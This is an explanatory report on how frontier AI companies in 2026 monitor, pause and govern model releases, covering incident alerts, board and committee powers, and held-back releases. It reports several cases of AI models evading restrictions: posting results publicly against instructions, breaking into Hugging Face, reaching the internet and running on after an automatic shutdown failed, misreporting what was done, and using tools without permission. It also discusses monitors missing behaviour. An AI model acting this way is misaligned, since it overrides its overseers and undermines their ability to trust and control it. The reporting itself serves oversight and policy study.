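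Fortune (2026) reported the last step as a call to pause immediately. Either way, the people on duty can stop a training run or an evaluation without first persuading the chief executive. They don't have to prove danger, because work continues only if somebody can show that the alarm was false. On the slow route, a chief executive may accept a risk that nobody has disproved.

That difference is reasonable because a false alarm here wastes only some computing time, while a missed warning could mean an attack on someone else's servers. The same rule would be much harder to apply to a public product, where pausing on every unresolved alert could cut off millions of people for no reason.

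The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to every use of the model with tools. Previously, the company concentrated on internal coding agents and frontier training runs, and left some tool-using work unmonitored. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot. Committing that much computing power while short of chips is some evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously.

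Still, 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for the decision add up to an hour in which a model may carry on. A group of agents working in parallel could do a great deal in that time, even though a person might not get far. The hour also excludes any time before the monitors notice a problem.

At least one alert has also failed to lead to the expected stop, according to *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus vite* (Olivier, 2026), an article in the French technology magazine Journal du Geek. The article also reports that OpenAI has launched a system called Control Room to interrupt research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. The output of frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

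A 35-second switch helps only a little if people take half an hour to decide whether to press it. OpenAI made a more important change when it automated some of those decisions. If a research model reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work. This will also stop some harmless work, but it protects against staff being asleep, unsure or reluctant to interrupt a colleague's expensive run. It does nothing about behaviour that the monitors miss, and OpenAI has found that its newer models are harder to monitor.

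Once an incident is under control, the warning returns to slower channels. Under its incident plan, OpenAI judges how severe the event was, notifies internal teams, investigates the cause and works out whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The alarm may come from an employee, a user, a regulator or the press as well as from a monitor. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. By November, employees could flag an incident for possible public disclosure, and disagreements went to the Safety Advisory Group. Employees can start this process without holding the senior posts that the chief executive's other advisers hold.

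### Would more layers help?

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt a model common in banking and other industries. The first line is the people who build and run the product, who are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, a team of employees who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of management.

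OpenAI has people in the first two roles. Its researchers and testers handle risks as they arise, and the Safety Advisory Group questions their conclusions. The group can't serve as the third line because the chief executive appoints it and it takes part in the decisions that an auditor would have to check. OpenAI does commit to security audits, but under its framework the results of its regular security assessments go to the company's leaders. A board that relies on managers to report on their own handling of risk will hear about problems late, or in their mildest form.

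Schuett argues more fully for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Auditors could find written procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. An auditor at OpenAI might compare the advisory group's recommendations with the final decisions, or send a false alert at three in the morning and time the response. The auditor could do either without knowing more about machine learning than the researchers do.

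Internal deployment needs separate attention because many procedures still focus on release. The Preparedness Framework covers only some systems that stay inside the company. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get round oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, proposed that a company create a team to supervise how its staff and its AI systems use new models internally, and a separate board to oversee that team. The company would write down who may use a model and for what, and the team would enforce these rules.

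OpenAI has since adopted part of this idea. By November 2026, a model and its safeguards had to pass a safety review before employees could use the model outside the research environment, and another before release to the public. In the first review, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The older framework often required no check at that stage. But the first review is a single check, whereas the team that Stix and colleagues propose would keep monitoring the model as employees found new uses for it and gave it access to more systems.

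People who run companies can reasonably object that each new layer takes time, and that a researcher who must satisfy four groups may put more effort into paperwork than into safety. Each group may also assume that another has looked properly. Experience in banking supports this objection. After the financial crisis, the British parliament's Commission on Banking Standards examined banks that had used the three lines, and concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the system had created a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities were "blurred", accountability was "diluted", and risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture it.

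The banks' experience is strong evidence against adding layers that only advise. OpenAI already has plenty of advice, and another committee that writes recommendations for the same chief executive would probably slow decisions without making them safer. The evidence against an auditor who reports to the directors is much weaker, because that auditor does not need to approve each launch and so need not delay any. An internal deployment team would cause more delay, but a company could limit this by giving the team a short deadline and a clear power to pause a particular use. The 30-minute rule is a good model because everyone paged knows what they have to establish, how long they have, and what should happen if they fail.

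## Can a board stop a release?

A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, so in principle it can also overrule a decision about a model. In practice, the board needs legal power over the decision and must be told about any findings that could justify stopping the release. The directors must be independent enough of the people who profit from a launch to judge it fairly. They must also be able to keep their seats after refusing a release, or their refusal may delay it by only a few days.

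### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The board could fire the chief executive if, for instance, it thought the company was selling dangerous capabilities too quickly, Fortune (2023) explained. On Friday 17 November it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 employees then threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, according to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Microsoft had no seat on the board but played a large part in Altman's return and in choosing new directors, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. Altman was back by late Tuesday. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

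Reuters reported soon afterwards that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal. Two unnamed people said the letter warned of a powerful AI discovery that could threaten humanity, and that the letter was a key development before the firing. After Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") in an email to staff. Q* could reportedly solve basic mathematical problems, which some staff saw as a sign that it could reason.

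It is unclear whether the directors saw the letter. One published version of the Reuters story says the researchers "wrote" it, while another, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), says they "sent" it. Reuters had not seen the letter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery*, a source told The Verge that the board never received the letter.

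The directors later gave other reasons when they testified in a lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, brought by Elon Musk, an early funder. Toner said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, had come to her with serious concerns about Altman. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto). McCauley said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). An independent review had also attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The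 court dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

The Q* project existed, but the claim that the letter played a role comes from two anonymous sources, and another anonymous source contradicts them. Toner's account also makes it unlikely that one alarming letter was the cause. The popular story, in which a board found a dangerous invention and tried to stop it, is probably wrong.

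The episode still shows how a board can fail. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. A board that learns of a release only after launch can't stop it, whatever its legal powers. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they still lost because staff could leave for Microsoft, and the board would have been left in charge of very little. The directors had also given the public only a vague reason for dismissing him. McCauley heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". A board that halted one model and published the test results behind its decision would have had a better case to put to staff, though nobody knows whether it would have been enough.

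### What do directors owe the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests before their own. Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision, so a board can turn down a profitable launch if it believes that lawsuits or lost trust would eventually cost the company more than the launch would earn.

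Directors can also face liability for failing to monitor their company's risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The stockholder argued that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. Directors of a frontier AI company would struggle to explain why they had never asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests.

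But directors owe these duties to the company, so an ordinary board has to explain how harm to strangers would also harm the business. That is easy if the company's own model helps someone build a weapon. It is much harder if five companies each add a little to a shared danger and nobody could trace the damage to any one of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. This form of company loosens the tie to profit by letting directors weigh stockholders' returns together with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public mission. Anthropic's mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The form protects directors who choose caution from investor lawsuits, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) points out, but it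 does much less to restrain directors who choose profit. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it.

The directors of OpenAI's commercial company have a stricter duty. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests. Two state attorneys general obtained this commitment in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised.

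### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September (Morris, 2024). OpenAI then described the committee as an independent body that could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed.

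The attorneys general turned some of this into formal commitments. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could have objected to the reorganisation. They agreed not to, on conditions that appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

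- The committee belongs to the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the commercial company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives all the safety information its directors get.
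- The Foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and it can remove them.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the commercial company's board.

The committee can halt a model even if it satisfies OpenAI's thresholds. This power is valuable because OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for some dangers, such as long-range autonomy, and the committee can act on them without waiting for the company to set one.

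It is less clear whether OpenAI must wait for the committee's approval before a launch. A true approval right would block a launch until the committee says yes, while a power to halt would let it go ahead unless the committee objects in time. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to wait. California required OpenAI to give the attorney general the contract containing the approval right, but not to publish it. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has final authority over releases, whereas Stokel-Walker describes the chief executive as the final decision-maker. The safest reading is that the chief executive decides, the committee can overrule him, and the committee also has an approval right whose scope outsiders can't check.

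The conditions also mention a power to halt only for releases. The committee oversees development too and can demand safeguards there, but neither state spelled out a power to stop a training run or internal deployment. The conditions don't cover decisions about publishing research results either.

The chair has the right to see what the company's directors see, but this helps only as far as executives keep the directors informed, and in 2023 executives told them little. Another clause may be more useful. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The committee could use this clause to have a researcher rerun a worrying test and report back directly.

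The committee's independence depends on its members. Kolter, the chair, is a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined him. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He has said the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the non-profit, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. That arrangement gives the Foundation the second director Delaware required who is not also a director of the company.

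Christiano is a good choice because he can read the evidence himself and has already disagreed with the company in public. If he resigned over a launch, people would notice. But his appointment means the government loses some of his help. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, and he now has to stay out of its model evaluations and anything else there that concerns OpenAI.

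Many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also owns 26% of the company. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That doesn't prove the control is illusory, because executives who expect a veto may fix or withdraw a model before the committee has to vote. Outsiders then couldn't tell a powerful committee from a useless one. The committee could settle the matter by publishing how often it asked for changes.

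If the committee vetoed a release, it would be better placed to survive than the board of 2023 was, because it can stop one model without dismissing a popular chief executive, which gives staff less reason to revolt. OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's written consent. It must also warn the state before it materially changes the committee's powers, but it doesn't need the state's permission to make the change. The published conditions also don't prevent the Foundation's board from replacing individual members of the committee.

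### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant.

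The filing for Anthropic's share sale that month set out two special shares. The trust holds one, which elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which elects the remaining three directors and carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public stockholders split the other 49.9%. If the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the public vote. Their share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

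| Who fills the seats | Number of seats | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; one vacancy |
| Founders, after the share sale | 3 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital |

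A single vacancy can erase the trust's four-to-three majority. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority, as Kingston noted. By October they held only three of the six filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the rules in force before the share sale. If the board had split along these lines over a launch that October, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote on his own company's plan.

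The trust also has less control over one of its four seats. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat and put the matter to an employee vote, 凤凰网 reported. It can do the same if the trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three of the seven seats without the employees' support. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety.

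*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. According to an earlier description, the trust received advance notice of certain major board actions, but that only helps trustees choose and advise directors. If the trustees disliked a launch, their main option would be to replace directors, which is slow when a release is days away.

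Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The directors may well be able to halt a release through their general authority over management. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on this point because its committee has that power in writing.

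Anthropic's arrangement is stronger against investors. If the founders and the trust agree to hold back a model, public stockholders can't vote them out. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised an older worry that stockholders could overrule the trust, and this arrangement answers much of it. But loops notes that the trust agreement is not public and may contain a way to dissolve the trust. A long pause would also make it harder for Anthropic to meet its computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

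The structure therefore protects cautious founders from investors much better than it protects the public from founders who are no longer cautious. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped to choose the first ones. The Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter compared Anthropic with the two other companies that gave guardians of a mission power over investors, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fortune (2026) described one of those earlier experiments as a spectacular failure and said the other company had already melted down once. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that companies find it harder to obey such guardians than to appoint them.

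### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company whose board can order it to stop a release. But no outside trust elects Alphabet's directors, and no state has required the board to put safety ahead of returns.

*The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) notes that Google was one of the best-known companies to go public with two classes of stock. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept shares with ten votes each, which have long given them a majority of the votes. They could defend an expensive pause against other investors, or replace directors who insisted on one. Advertising income makes it easier for Alphabet, Google's parent company, to afford a delay, but its directors also oversee search, YouTube and a cloud business, so a warning about one model may get less of their attention. The councils that review Google DeepMind's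 response plans are well below the board, and Google DeepMind doesn't promise that a particular finding will reach anyone above them.

### Designing an independent safety board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, covers what a company has to decide when setting up a board: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. The paper sets out options rather than recommending one design, but some options have a better record than others.

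A company that appoints the members of an oversight board can usually remove them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and cancelled it little more than a week later, after staff objected to some of its members. A board that chooses its own successors, like Anthropic's trust, is harder to remove, but nobody can easily correct it if it strays from its purpose. To reduce that risk, the company could let universities or a public body appoint some members. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on some of the company's decisions about what users may post, shows that an oversight board can be independent of the company's directors. None of its members sat on Meta's board of directors when The Verge compared it with OpenAI's committee in 2024.

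Board members should see the evidence as well as the executives' summary of it. At OpenAI, that would mean the test results, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and any dissent report. Given Toner's experience, they should also be able to question testers without managers in the room.

An advisory board has to rely on publicity. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-armed drones, although most of its AI ethics board had opposed even a limited trial. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid the outcry. The board's advice had some effect, but only after the company had ignored it, and members can use the threat of resigning only once. If a company released a model's weights openly against its board's advice, an outcry would come too late, because the weights can't be recalled once others have downloaded them.

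A binding veto avoids this, but it gives a few people great power over a product that may help millions, perhaps with no one able to correct their mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be a veto that lasts, say, 60 days and that the board can renew only by publishing its reasons. The executives could not just wait for the board to lose interest, and the public could judge the board's reasons.

### Do directors have the expertise and time?

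A fair objection is that directors work part-time. Narasimhan, for example, also runs a drug company. Launches come often, and Anthropic's researchers needed weeks to check Mythos Preview's attack on AES. Directors who met for an afternoon would have little chance of finding an error in work like that. They might approve everything out of politeness, or delay harmless models because they didn't understand them.

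This is a good argument against asking directors to repeat the testers' work, but a weaker one against giving them a veto. Drug companies often ask an independent committee of doctors and statisticians to monitor a trial and recommend stopping it if patients are being harmed, rather than having directors read every patient's file. In the same way, a safety board with a few technical staff of its own could ask whether the tests were hard enough, whether anyone qualified disagreed, and how the company responded. Directors can tell whether the company answered a dissent report without having the expertise to train a neural network.

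The board could limit its review to cases in which a model first crosses a threshold, the company wants to resume work after a halt, or the chief executive wants to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. These cases should go to the board automatically, because if the chief executive chose which ones were important enough, the directors would again depend on the person they are supposed to check.

Speed is a more serious problem in an emergency. A board could hardly arrange a call within the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for a high-priority alert, so staff have to stop the model first, and the directors can then decide whether to restart it.

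## What happened when companies held back?

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its model GPT-4o into a single week to meet its May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In 2026, test results sometimes led companies to delay a release. Anthropic and OpenAI held back a model, a training run or a research result in at least seven publicly known cases.

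| Case in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | Internal deployment and limited release | Nine weeks, until Anthropic generally released a model of the same class | Anthropic diverted risky requests to another model |
| OpenAI's long-running model, described in July | Internal deployment | Work on new tests and safeguards | Length not given; over several weeks before 20 July | Tests of the new safeguards |
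| OpenAI's training after the Hugging Face break-in, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Public products, and research that met new rules | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | New security requirements |
| Astra, August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Work on Astra that met them | 27 days from the announcement to the first release | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
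| OpenAI's training, September | Training, testing and tool use with its newest models | ChatGPT and other public products | No date set in advance | OpenAI's condition was confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October | Work on later models | Permanent for this model | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | Publication of the methods and of the algorithms' names | The companies' move to newer standards | No end date | Still withheld |

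### Mythos Preview

Amazon's cloud business began offering Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a gated research preview, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Only organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws, could use it. Anthropic was worried about the model's hacking ability, but limiting access also denied most of its customers a model that was much better at ordinary work. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 80.8% for Anthropic's previous best model, according to WaveSpeed's *what is claude mythos preview*.

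Anthropic never intended to keep such abilities from the public for good. WaveSpeed quotes the company as having no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but an "eventual goal" of letting users safely deploy models of its class. The fan site mythos.one dates the next step to 9 June, when Anthropic generally released Claude Fable 5. Selected users got Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Fable 5 passes requests that look risky, such as those about hacking or biology, to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. (Three days later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they stayed offline until July.)

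So Anthropic stopped holding back when it thought it could separate the dangerous uses from the rest. Separating them depends on recognising dangerous requests, which is hard in security work because a defender looking for a flaw may ask the same question as an attacker. The delay also gave the chosen organisations a nine-week head start, which is enough time to find and repair many flaws, but probably not enough for everyone who uses the software to install the repairs.

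### A pause inside OpenAI

OpenAI's first case involved a model that outsiders could not use. In May 2026 the company announced that an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI reported on 20 July that staff using the model under monitoring had found that it kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped.

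In one test, the model published its results on a public website, although staff had told it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but people competing on the same problem had already seen it, and the pause could not undo that. Six later record-setting entries drew on the work, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The published result was harmless, a quicker way to train a small language model.

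After stopping internal access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

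This is decent evidence that the safeguards helped, but the set of replays was small and OpenAI graded the misses itself. Mowshowitz, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, praised the company for pausing and for describing the problem in detail. He objected that people now expect models to be misaligned, and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. His criticism fits this case fairly well. OpenAI changed the model's training, but it decided to restore access mainly because it could catch the bad behaviour, rather than because it had shown that the model no longer tended towards it.

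### Astra

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and told the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually, so it was deciding only when and how.

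OpenAI had already begun slowing down after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters on 1 September, and OpenAI, in a post the same day, both attributed this pause to the break-in, though people often connect it with the finding about Astra.

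The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI was holding back such runs for future versions of Astra, so the delay probably affected later models more than the one about to be released. Sam Altman said that new models would still arrive soon but that the pause would affect releases further ahead, according to Liu Xiaojie of the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). OpenAI also moved resources into safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

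On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model to selected organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for trusted testers at first and planned to open them to more defenders later.

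OpenAI justified the release by pointing to stronger safeguards. It reported that in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI runs separate filters behind the refusals, so the case for release depended heavily on those filters.

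OpenAI also needed to show that Astra would not cause harm on its own. It reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor, so it may have received fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI had other evidence of improvement, including that Astra never took the bait in the tests that offered it.

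### The second training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI soon had to stop training again. On 20 September a research agent that should have had no direct internet access reached an outside service. Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alarm. OpenAI therefore exceeded its own 30-minute limit for pausing by two hours.

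OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and paused the training, testing and tool use of its newest models. It stopped more work than it had after the July incident, although it considered this one less serious. Beijing Business Today reported that OpenAI also decided never to restart the affected run and to begin a new one with more alignment training. Abandoning the run was more expensive than delaying it, because the computing time already spent on it was wasted. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the pause to a growing number of reports of AI agents going rogue.

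The pause covered only part of OpenAI and did not reach its customers. ChatGPT kept running, and OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, that same week, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). This was not necessarily inconsistent with the pause, because the fault lay in the research environment.

A decision reported on 28 September did affect customers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it after researchers raised concerns during testing. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might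 be unsafe.

The same model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain said it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to do things it should not. Capability tests alone would have given OpenAI good reason to release the model.

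Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model. Ray's description fits better because OpenAI shifted its effort to later models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers waited about a month longer than planned for an improved Astra. Whether the wait made them safer depends on how OpenAI fixed the two faults. A company can respond to a failed test by making the next model behave better in general, or by training it until it passes that test.

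OpenAI had a finished model, a target date and a developer conference the next day, but it gave up the release because of the model's behaviour. This is the best evidence from 2026 that testing can stop a launch. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4o's launch date had limited its testing.

Anthropic's position changed too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By late September, after Claude models had entered outside systems during tests, it had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. It had also frozen the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to Beijing Business Today.

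### Withholding a result

The joint statement about cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 5 December is the clearest case in which the danger came from a result rather than a model. OpenAI had made Astra safer by adding filters, but neither company could do that with a result. They could decide only what to reveal, to whom and when.

The US government had already hinted at the findings on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic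 and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

Both messages may be true if an attack is possible but still slow, expensive or limited to certain systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent. The companies' plans suggest more urgency than their wording. They know what the weaknesses are, and they brought a move that was several years away forward to a matter of months, starting with their most important systems.

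The case for withholding the methods is good, because publishing them would help attackers immediately, while defenders need months or years to replace their cryptography. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge. Attackers would know where to look if the names were published, but without them, a hospital or bank with limited staff can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Bitcoin owners likewise couldn't tell whether the mathematics that protects their transactions was affected. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 before losing the gain by mid-afternoon, The Rupture Brief reported.

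The companies defend this research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She is probably right, but that also means secrecy can work only until adversaries make those discoveries. Anthropic acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so nobody else can tell how quickly they did it. The Rupture Brief warned that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The companies set a date for moving their own systems, but none for publishing the methods. EFF made the same complaint about GPT-2 in 2019.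 It has less force here because a fix exists and the companies told the public to adopt it, but a date for reviewing whether to keep the methods secret would still be useful.

### What the public record leaves out

The companies have published very little about the expense and delay these decisions caused. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was an estimate of the computing power that monitoring uses. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

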